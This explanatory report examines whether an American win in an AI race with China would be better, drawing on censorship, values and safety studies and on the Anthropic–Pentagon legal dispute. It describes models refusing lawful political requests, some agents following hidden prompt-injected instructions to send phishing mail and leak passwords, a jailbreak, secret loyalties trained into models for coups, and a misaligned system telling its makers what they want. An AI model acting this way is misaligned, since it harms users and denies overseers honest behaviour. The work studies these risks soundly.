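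Agencies enforce the order through contracts. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued in December by the White House budget office (OMB), told agencies to put the requirements into new contracts, add them to existing ones where practicable, and update their purchasing procedures by 11 March 2026. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a policy letter on applying the two principles to its own purchases. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), considers OMB's guidance fairly limited. It bans no particular model and mostly requires vendors to explain how they built, trained and modified their models.

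Both governments are telling companies how their models should handle politics. The American rule may also affect models used outside government, since a company that sells everyone the same model might change it for everyone to keep its federal contracts. But an American company can give up those contracts and publish what it likes, and the order doesn't require official approval before the public can use a model. A Chinese company can't opt out of its government's rules if it wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China. This difference favours the values premise.

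It is less clear what the difference means for the systems the arms-race argument is about. The American guidance exempts national security systems, and China's registration requirement concerns services for the public, so a superintelligence in a military laboratory might not be subject to either.

### Subjects that models avoid

Chinese law seems to have a large effect on what Chinese models will discuss. Pan and Xu tested nine models from 2023 and 2025 on 145 questions about Chinese politics, including protests, dissidents, ethnic minorities and Taiwan. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent, while the five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but refusal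 rates differed much more by country than by language.

Some models also gave false answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models that Pan and Xu checked. The rate for two other Chinese models, Baichuan and ChatGLM, was about 8 percent, within the American range.

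Pan and Xu can't prove that the law causes the refusals, but they have some evidence that it does. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which would be unexpected if the Chinese models were merely less capable. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. But its origins in academic research may also explain its openness, and one early model is weak evidence.

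Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a newer experiment in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, changing only the place where each request is set. They wrote 216 political requests, all for lawful, non-violent activities such as drafting a statement or organising a petition, and set each one in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. They gave the requests in English to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.6.

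| Models | Refusals, set in China | Refusals, set in a foreign democracy | Refusals, set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city. When the request named Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

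The Chinese models refused most often when a request could bring people together. They refused 60 percent of requests to organise something, compared with 33 percent of requests to express an opinion. They refused 54 percent of requests to organise people even when the aim was to support the government. Political scientists have found the same priority in Chinese censorship of social media, which has tolerated much criticism but suppressed posts that could lead to collective action. The models were stricter about criticism, refusing 42 percent of requests to criticise the government without organising anyone.

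The American models shared part of this pattern. They refused almost no requests about foreign democracies but nearly a quarter of those about China, and they also refused requests for help with organising more often than requests to express an opinion. Their developers might want this to protect users, since organising a petition in Beijing can be dangerous. An AI-written summary on an OECD site, *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), reports that major American models often refuse to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticise democratic ones. This is consistent with the experiment, though a summary of this kind is weak evidence.

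Language matters more in Liu and colleagues' results than in Pan and Xu's. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the extra refusals for requests about China fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. The Chinese models had partly switched to evasion, avoiding helping without openly refusing in 23 percent of their Chinese answers, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting only refusals would therefore make the models seem more open in Chinese than they were.

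The US government has run a slightly different test, of how often a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's positions. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The test used 190 questions, according to the news site iHLS. DeepSeek's V3.1 model repeated such narratives in only 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 percent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

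CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a longer list of questions, so the scores are not comparable with those from its earlier test. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that, on average, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A student who uses Kimi in Spanish would therefore encounter much less of the party's influence than one who uses it in Chinese.

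Chinese models do not necessarily refuse more in general. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how often models refused or flagged material based on Wikipedia articles. From July to September 2025, the rate was 3.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, about 2.6 percent for DeepSeek and 1.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. The topics DeepSeek refused or flagged included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals, while GPT-5's included political animosity.

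Liu and colleagues also compared refusals of plainly harmful requests, half of them political, such as help with rigging elections or suppressing opponents. The Chinese models seemed especially strict about the political ones, by 18 percentage points, but random relabelling of the models would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The gap disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini, the most permissive American models. So a model's nationality is a poor guide to whether it will refuse harmful political requests, although it predicts quite well whether the model will help with a petition in Shanghai.

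### Moral judgements

A model's nationality predicts even less about its views on private morality. Haslett and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires that researchers use to compare cultures. The first has 36 statements about moral principles such as care, loyalty and respect for authority. The second has 19 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty can be justified. Each model answered 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese. Haslett and colleagues compared the results with those of about 1,000 people on the first questionnaire and 5,200 on the second, roughly half Chinese and half American.

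All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey questions, the Chinese models leaned slightly less towards American views than the American models did, but the difference was only about a tenth the size of the lean itself. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, had little effect. Like the Americans, the models considered homosexuality and casual sex more acceptable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less acceptable. The Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones.

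This result is striking for anyone who expects "core socialist values" to show up everywhere in a Chinese model. But Haslett and colleagues used only the survey's section on ethics, because the Chinese respondents had not answered some of its questions about security and political regimes. Their study therefore provides little evidence about how models judge governments, the subject that matters most to the values premise. The questionnaire on moral principles is also not a very good test of nationality, because the average Chinese answer resembled individual Americans' answers slightly more than those of individual Chinese people. Even so, the models leaned much further towards the Americans than the average Chinese answer did.

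Differences between countries reappear when the subject is politics. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024, published in a journal in 2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked a range of models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then checked the descriptions for moral approval or disapproval. Models from different regions judged the figures differently. But a single model also gave different judgements in different languages, and American models disagreed with one another about progressive values. The Chinese models divided between those focused on users in China and those focused on users abroad.

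The "creators" in the title are therefore companies as much as countries. An American official who wants AI to have American values would have to specify which American company's values, and the order against "woke AI" shows that the government disagrees with some of them.

One company's model can give different political judgements in different languages. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which was which, picked the answer originally in Chinese as more favourable to the Chinese government 75 percent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, their choices were no better than chance. With an AI model as the judge, the figure for questions about China was 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude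 Opus.

Waight and colleagues found the same pattern in other countries. Across 37 countries with their own dominant language, models tended to praise a government more in its own language when it allowed the press less freedom. They repeated several of these tests in 2026 with the newest models and got similar results. An American model can thus favour the Chinese government in Chinese without anyone at the company intending it.

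In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tried to infer models' values from their choices instead of their stated opinions. They gave each model many choices between pairs of outcomes and worked out what weight on each outcome would best explain its decisions. These weights can be used to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country the model would trade for one life in another. They argue that the choices are coherent enough to count as a value system, and that this system emerges in training and goes beyond repeating the biases in the training text.

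If these findings are right, they are a problem for the values premise, because a model could end up with priorities that neither its developer nor its government chose. The exchange rates still call for some caution, because a model that has to choose will produce one even if it would normally decline to rank people by nationality. A lopsided rate in one American model would also be evidence only about that model. Comparing the two countries would require running the same test on many models from each.

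### Safety behaviour

American models' largest measured advantage is in resisting misuse. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Part of the evaluation tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as handling a user's email. An attacker can hide instructions in a message or website that the agent reads. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, was 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords.

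CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's refusals. With this jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

These findings are less useful as evidence about Chinese values. An agent that sends its user's password to a stranger doesn't reflect anyone's values, especially not those of a government that worries about control. NIST also describes R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. The same model kept closely to the party's positions and helped with almost any crime, so a developer can evidently put a lot of work into political control and much less into safety.

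The tests also can't show whether the results apply to Chinese models generally or only to DeepSeek's, because all three Chinese models in the evaluation came from that company. The American models came from two companies that spend heavily on safety. A comparison with Meta's or xAI's models, or with Alibaba's, might have come out differently. The evaluation was also part of a political project. The Trump administration had ordered it in its AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it showed "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but independent tests of newer models from more companies would be more convincing.

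If such tests showed that American companies take more care, that would be a better reason to want an American victory than the claim about democratic values, though racing could gradually reduce that advantage.

### From today's answers to a superintelligence

The arms-race argument is about systems far more capable than any of these, and questionnaires probably cannot predict how such systems would act. Even today's models can act differently from how they answer. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues asked Chinese models only to say whether a request involved organising people. Three of the four answered without refusing, and 95 percent of the time they correctly said that mere criticism did not. Yet the Chinese models as a group had refused to help with a large share of such criticism, so what a model could judge correctly was a poor guide to what it would do.

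Small changes in wording can also affect a model's answers. Five of the models that Haslett and colleagues tested refused to answer when asked whether some actions, such as abortion, were justifiable, but several of them answered once the instructions gave them a nationality. If one added sentence can change whether a model gives an opinion at all, it seems rash to infer from such answers what a superintelligence would do with years of freedom to act. A misaligned system might also give its makers the answers they wanted.

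An obedient system's answers would also be weak evidence of how it would act. A superintelligence that supported free elections in every questionnaire could still help a president stay in power illegally if it obeyed him.

Anyone who has a copy of a model can also easily change its values. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) reports that further training on a culture's norms brought a model's answers closer to that culture's, including on material unlike what it had trained on. Waight and colleagues needed only a few thousand news articles to make an American model more favourable to Beijing. An American company can use the same technique to remove the party's influence from an open-weight Chinese model, though it may not find all of it. The Chinese government could likewise retrain a stolen American model.

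## Whether the winning government would use AI better

If anyone who holds a powerful model can retrain it, the values its makers gave it matter less than who controls it. An obedient superintelligence would serve its government's purposes, including the bad ones. Proponents of the arms-race argument therefore need to show either that American leaders would want better things than Chinese leaders, or that other Americans could stop their leaders from doing the worst things. The second claim is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on who is president.

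### What can stop each government

American institutions have sometimes corrected serious abuses of surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the programme was illegal, and Congress voted to end it the next month. The correction was slow and depended on a leak, and the government charged Snowden with espionage. But newspapers could publish the documents, judges could rule against the government, and the government obeyed.

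Americans can also refuse to work for the state. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse.

Chinese leaders openly reject such checks. In January 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, told judges to resist judicial independence as a false Western ideal. A law passed that year requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later the authorities halted the stock-market listing of his company Ant, which would have been the largest in history, and Ma had no realistic chance of winning a lawsuit against the government. He was not seen in public for about three months.

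The worst documented results of this lack of restraint are in Xinjiang, the home of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered its mobile app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that it prompted officials to investigate people for behavior such as using too much electricity or avoiding their front door. According to a leaked directive that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and put 706 in criminal detention.

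The Chinese government described the camps as vocational training centres meant to prevent terrorism after several deadly attacks. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

This is strong evidence about what the Communist Party would do with better tools, but it also implicates American companies. The Associated Press (AP) reported in *Silicon Valley enabled brutal mass detention and surveillance in China, internal documents show* (2025) that American firms had largely designed and built China's surveillance state. IBM, for example, worked with a Chinese defence contractor on a national policing system, and a former IBM partner later supplied software to the police in Xinjiang. The companies generally said they had obeyed the law. That may well be true, but American law did much less to protect Uyghurs from American products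 than to protect Americans from their own police.

### Democratic AI in the Gulf

American companies are now helping to build AI infrastructure for governments that their citizens cannot vote out. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The chairman of G42, the Emirati company building it, is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The same month, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, agreed to buy Nvidia chips, starting with 18,000.

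OpenAI joined the Abu Dhabi project with a one-gigawatt data centre called Stargate UAE. This was the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries, a programme the company had launched two weeks earlier for governments that wanted to build on "democratic AI rails". The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties, so "democratic" here can only describe where the technology comes from.

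Supporters of these agreements argue that the Gulf states would otherwise buy from the Chinese company Huawei, and that Washington can attach security conditions to American chips. This argument is reasonable if the goal is for the world to run on American technology. Hosting a data centre doesn't give a government control of the models inside it, but the government could send soldiers into the building. That risk is probably tolerable for an ordinary chatbot, but much less so for a system that could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

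Dario Amodei made a similar distinction in a memo to Anthropic's staff that WIRED published in July 2025. He still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, because authoritarian governments could use them to gain military power, but he wanted Anthropic to seek investment from the region. He admitted that the money would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success". Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's funding round that September.

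Amodei's distinction holds up fairly well, because a small shareholder can't order a company to hand over its model. He conceded, though, that Gulf governments could gain some soft power over the company if it hoped for further investment. He accepted the money because Anthropic had failed to keep other AI companies from taking it and needed capital to stay at the frontier. If such competition makes companies relax the principles that were supposed to make their victory desirable, the value gap shrinks as they race.

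### The company that refused the Pentagon

Seven months after the memo leaked, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the models since 2024 under terms that barred both uses but allowed offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

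According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pete Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February 2026 that his concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He told Anthropic to give in by five o'clock on 27 February. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

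Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business.

Anthropic set these limits because it thought Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill people without human control, and that the law had not caught up with what AI made possible in surveillance. A promise to obey the law therefore did not satisfy the company. A US intelligence report declassified in 2023 describes how agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers, including kinds they would usually need a warrant to obtain directly. A model that combined such data on millions of people might produce something close to mass surveillance without anyone breaking the law.

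The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the dispute was mainly over who gets to decide. The government has a good argument that it should, since voters elected the president, not Amodei. People who worry about concentrated power should therefore also worry about a company deciding which military operations its product may support.

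The government also had a practical worry that people could die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the government cited. Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that its terms ruled out an operation the Pentagon was considering.

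This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the national security version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. Amodei has also said that the company never objected to particular military operations, which is hard to reconcile with the government's account. In any case, a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Whether the government may also punish the supplier is a harder question.

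Two federal courts have given different answers under different laws. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, one law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, concerns acts by "any person".

| | California district court, August 2026 | D.C. appeals court, September 2026 |
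|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did it violate the right to free speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic. Officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which would be surprising if they thought the company was a saboteur.

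The appeals court in Washington saw the same unpredictability as a reason to side with the government. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority left weighing such risks to the president and the secretary of war. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

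For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's injunction blocks the broader ban. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

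So an American developer can refuse its government, though it may face consequences. Anthropic criticised the president's policy, sued him, won one of its two cases and stayed in business. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, as did 149 former judges. Nothing like this happened when Jack Ma offended Chinese regulators. But other American companies may now hesitate to follow Anthropic. The appeals ruling may let the government use the power it used against Anthropic on domestic suppliers whose restrictions get in its way, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

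Anthropic's refusal also did not keep AI from the military, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. One company's limits work only if its competitors keep similar ones. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the Pentagon really accepted much the same limits from OpenAI that it blacklisted Anthropic for, the limits were probably not its main objection. But the details may differ, especially on who decides whether a particular use is allowed.

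### Safety rules at home

Neither government clearly makes its own developers take more care than the other does. If one did, it might deserve to win for that reason too. China's binding rules are mostly about content and don't cover models that a laboratory keeps for its own research. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese national standards committee updated in September 2025, lists loss of control among the risks of AI, but it is only guidance.

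American federal policy relies on companies' cooperation. In January 2025 Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Under a June 2026 order, the NSA tests advanced models, but companies do not have to take part.

The White House has since asked for more. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have signed a voluntary accord, and in December they agreed on dates for implementing it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. These steps are sensible,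 but no law requires the companies to take them.

The binding American rules on AI come mainly from the states. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In November, its attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, a suit OpenAI called unfair. The case shows a real difference from China, where a provincial government could hardly sue a leading AI company during a supposed race against the wishes of the national leadership.

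Chinese leaders could stop a dangerous project more quickly than American leaders could, because they need no new law or judge's approval. They have used that power over AI mostly to control political content. American companies publish more about safety. In the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2025, Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, while Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. Companies score higher on the index for public disclosure, and Chinese companies disclose less, so it may exaggerate the difference in actual care. Any safety lead American companies have comes more from their own choices than from federal law, and the US government has just shown that it can punish a company for some of those choices.

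### Power without helpers

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks. The surveillance system in Xinjiang depended on large numbers of officials who visited homes and typed what they saw into an app. In a democracy this dependence is a safeguard, because people can refuse illegal orders or tell a journalist about them.

AI that could replace these people would remove the safeguard. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could take over a country, even an established democracy. A president could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone with access to a system's training could give it a secret loyalty that carried over to later versions. Or a few people could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or hack their opponents. Courts and elections would still exist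 on paper, but a judge's order would have little effect if the people controlling the AI systems refused to carry it out.

This would make the two countries more alike. Xi Jinping also depends on officials who may be slow to carry out orders, but the United States has more independent institutions to lose. A secretive national project to reach superintelligence, which Leopold Aschenbrenner wants for security, would increase the danger because few people outside the executive branch would know what the system could do.

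Possible protections include giving Congress and the courts advanced AI of their own, having several companies share control of a system, and having developers train models to refuse clearly illegal orders. The last of these conflicts with the ruling on Anthropic. For the majority, it was enough that Claude might fail to do what the military wanted, even without a finding that Anthropic meant any harm. Any model that can refuse an illegal order might also refuse a lawful one by mistake, so by that standard the safeguard itself could make a supplier a risk.

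American courts have also tended to defer to the government in emergencies. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Under the wider policy, the government imprisoned about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, because of their ancestry. Congress apologised and paid compensation in 1988. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's measures while it considered Anthropic's case, stressing that the country was in "an active military conflict". Courts could see a race for superintelligence as an emergency for as long as it lasted.

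There are some signs of weaker oversight. In September 2026, Hegseth created a panel called Project Meridian to advise on future military technology, with Elon Musk and the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey among its leaders. Three watchdog groups sued because it met privately. International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records. Trump has also directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks them about their work, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says*. Private groups could still sue, and a judge sided with them, which Uyghurs in China could not hope for. But courts usually act after the fact, which might be too late with superintelligence.

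### Better now, better later and worth a race

The argument about governments contains three claims, and people often defend the first when they need to defend the third. The first is that the American government is better now. This is clearly true for people living under the two governments, but less clear for everybody else. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans, and its terms for the Pentagon expressly allowed foreign intelligence analysis. Brazilians and Kenyans cannot vote in American elections, and American institutions did not prevent the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

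How a government treats its own citizens is also an imperfect guide to how it treats other countries. Amodei himself has written that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the party's use of AI. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage might rule foreigners too, and Xinjiang is probably the best evidence of how the party treats people who never agreed to its rule. So the first claim still favours the United States, though less strongly for foreigners than for Americans.

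The second claim is that the American government would remain better than China's once it had superintelligence. Nobody has evidence about this, and the risk of a takeover at home is a strong reason for doubt. China's government could also improve. Rendall and colleagues mention that growth driven by AI might encourage liberalisation, although China's enormous growth since the 1980s has not brought free elections.

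Doubts about the second claim reduce the value gap without removing it. Suppose leadership by a democratic United States would be worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a dictatorship by either country 0.4. If American democracy were certain to survive, the gap would be 0.6, measured as a share of the value of an American victory. With an even chance of survival, an American victory would be worth 0.7 and the gap would be about 0.43. The gap falls to 0.33, the switching point in the earlier illustration, only when the chance of survival is one in three. Someone can therefore be quite pessimistic about American democracy and still prefer an American victory by a wide margin.

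The third claim is that this difference justifies the risks of racing, which depends partly on whether racing damages American institutions. In the same illustration, racing alone brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and an 80 percent chance of winning, compared with 5 and 50 percent if both sides hold back. If American democracy has a 70 percent chance of surviving victory whether or not the country races, racing alone is worth about 0.63 and mutual restraint about 0.58. If racing lowers that chance to 50 percent, racing alone is worth 0.54, less than mutual restraint.

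The numbers are invented, but the possibility is realistic. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth demanded that AI contracts allow "any lawful use" and put the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment.

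## Western assumptions in the two-sided picture

Almost four in five people live outside the United States and China. People who make the arms-race argument want the rest of the world to hope for an American victory, but they rarely ask what people in other countries want from AI.

The two-sided picture of AI development depends on assumptions that probably seem more natural in Washington than in Nairobi. It assumes that only two parties matter and that American or Western values can stand for everybody's. Other countries are assumed to have no values of their own to put into AI, so they must pick a side. China is assumed to be united behind a single plan. Western leadership is treated as the normal state of the world, so any change looks like a threat.

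### Everybody else in the race

The assumption that there are two parties is roughly right for the most capable models, since the leading ones are American and their closest followers are mostly Chinese. It is wrong for the supply chain, because a Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. American limits on Chinese chip-making therefore depend on the Dutch government, which has for years kept ASML from shipping its best machines to China.

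Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, adds Southeast Asia to the picture in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (2025). He notes that Malaysia has 13 percent of the world market for packaging, assembling and testing chips, and that restricted chips reach China through the region. He borrows the term "multiplexity" from Amitav Acharya, an Indian-born scholar of international relations, to describe a world in which no single power can dominate, economies depend on one another, and companies and regional bodies also shape events. This describes the chip trade well, but Malaysia's share of chip packaging gives it no say over what anyone does with a finished model. The two-party picture may therefore still be right about who would control a superintelligence.

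People in other countries also help put values into models. Before ChatGPT came out, workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI could train its systems to avoid them. OpenAI set the categories, so the workers helped teach the model values they had not chosen. Similarly, Zimbabwe reportedly agreed in 2018 to let the Chinese company CloudWalk train its software on Zimbabweans' faces in return for a facial-recognition system.

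Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak introduced a series of essays on China for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry. They object to talk of a "values war" between the United States and China because, they write, it implies that the rest of the world is "somehow void of values" or waiting for somebody to supply them. Scholars elsewhere have written extensively about values in technology. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued in 2020 that Western companies were repeating colonial patterns in Africa by selling AI that suited their own interests and crowded out local products. Sabelo Mhlambi proposed that AI governance should start from *ubuntu*, the southern African idea that people become persons through their relationships with others. In Mexico, Paola Ricaurte has criticised data systems for imposing one way of knowing the world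 on everyone.

These scholars might disagree with one another about a superintelligence. Their criticisms make it hard to present "American AI" as the neutral human option, but they also apply to Chinese companies, so they are not reasons to prefer a Chinese victory.

The American government has not always offered friendly countries a place on its side. In January 2025 the Biden administration published rules that would have let 18 close allies buy advanced AI chips with few limits, while capping sales to most other countries. The caps covered India and Poland, a member of NATO, so Aschenbrenner's "free world" evidently included more countries than Washington trusted with its chips. Trump rescinded the rules before they took effect.

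### McInerney on race and civilisation

The best-known criticism of how the arms-race argument portrays China is *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), by Kerry McInerney, a Cambridge researcher who works on gender, race and technology. Drawing on Asian American and Asian diaspora studies, she argues that talk of an AI arms race builds on the myth of a "clash of civilizations" between the West and the East, which makes the United States and China look like opposed cultures and leaves little room for cooperation. She also argues that such talk revives old European and American fears that China will overrun or control the West, and she calls the result "Yellow Techno-Peril".

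The idea of a clash of civilisations comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued in 1993 that culture would be the main source of conflict after the Cold War. In an earlier essay for the AI Now Institute, McInerney explains that Huntington thought such conflicts were so hard to settle because they are about what people are. People can compromise over money or change their political views, but Huntington called what they are "a given that cannot be changed". If that were true of the United States and China, China would be a threat merely by existing, and the two countries would have nothing to negotiate.

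McInerney's main example is the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI, which said that the "AI competition is also a values competition" and called China's use of AI a "chilling precedent" for individual liberty. She also cites a 2017 Pentagon report that warned that giving China access to the same technologies might help it become superior. She considers worries about Chinese surveillance "urgent and necessary", but thinks the commission made a conflict of civilisations seem both inevitable and just.

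She traces the older fears through two histories, one of which concerns technology as a measure of worth. Drawing on the historian Michael Adas, she describes how nineteenth-century Europeans came to judge how civilised a society was by its machines and mathematics, and used their own lead to justify colonial rule. Ideas about intelligence served a similar purpose. If a technical lead shows that a civilisation is better, a Chinese lead is an insult as well as a strategic problem.

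This may partly explain the American reaction to DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) quotes Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir telling Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". Others called the model a "Sputnik moment". Over a longer period, Western leadership looks less like the natural order, since China still manufactured more than Europe in 1790.

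The other history is techno-Orientalism, which pictures Asia as technically advanced but inhuman. Colonial employers described indentured Asian labourers as insensitive, machine-like and suited to routine work. McInerney sees the same idea in the modern image of China as a "human factory" with a vast, obedient workforce. She also describes a gendered form of the stereotype, citing the scholar Anne Anlin Cheng, who argues that Western culture has long treated Asian women as ornamental and artificial, almost as the first cyborgs.

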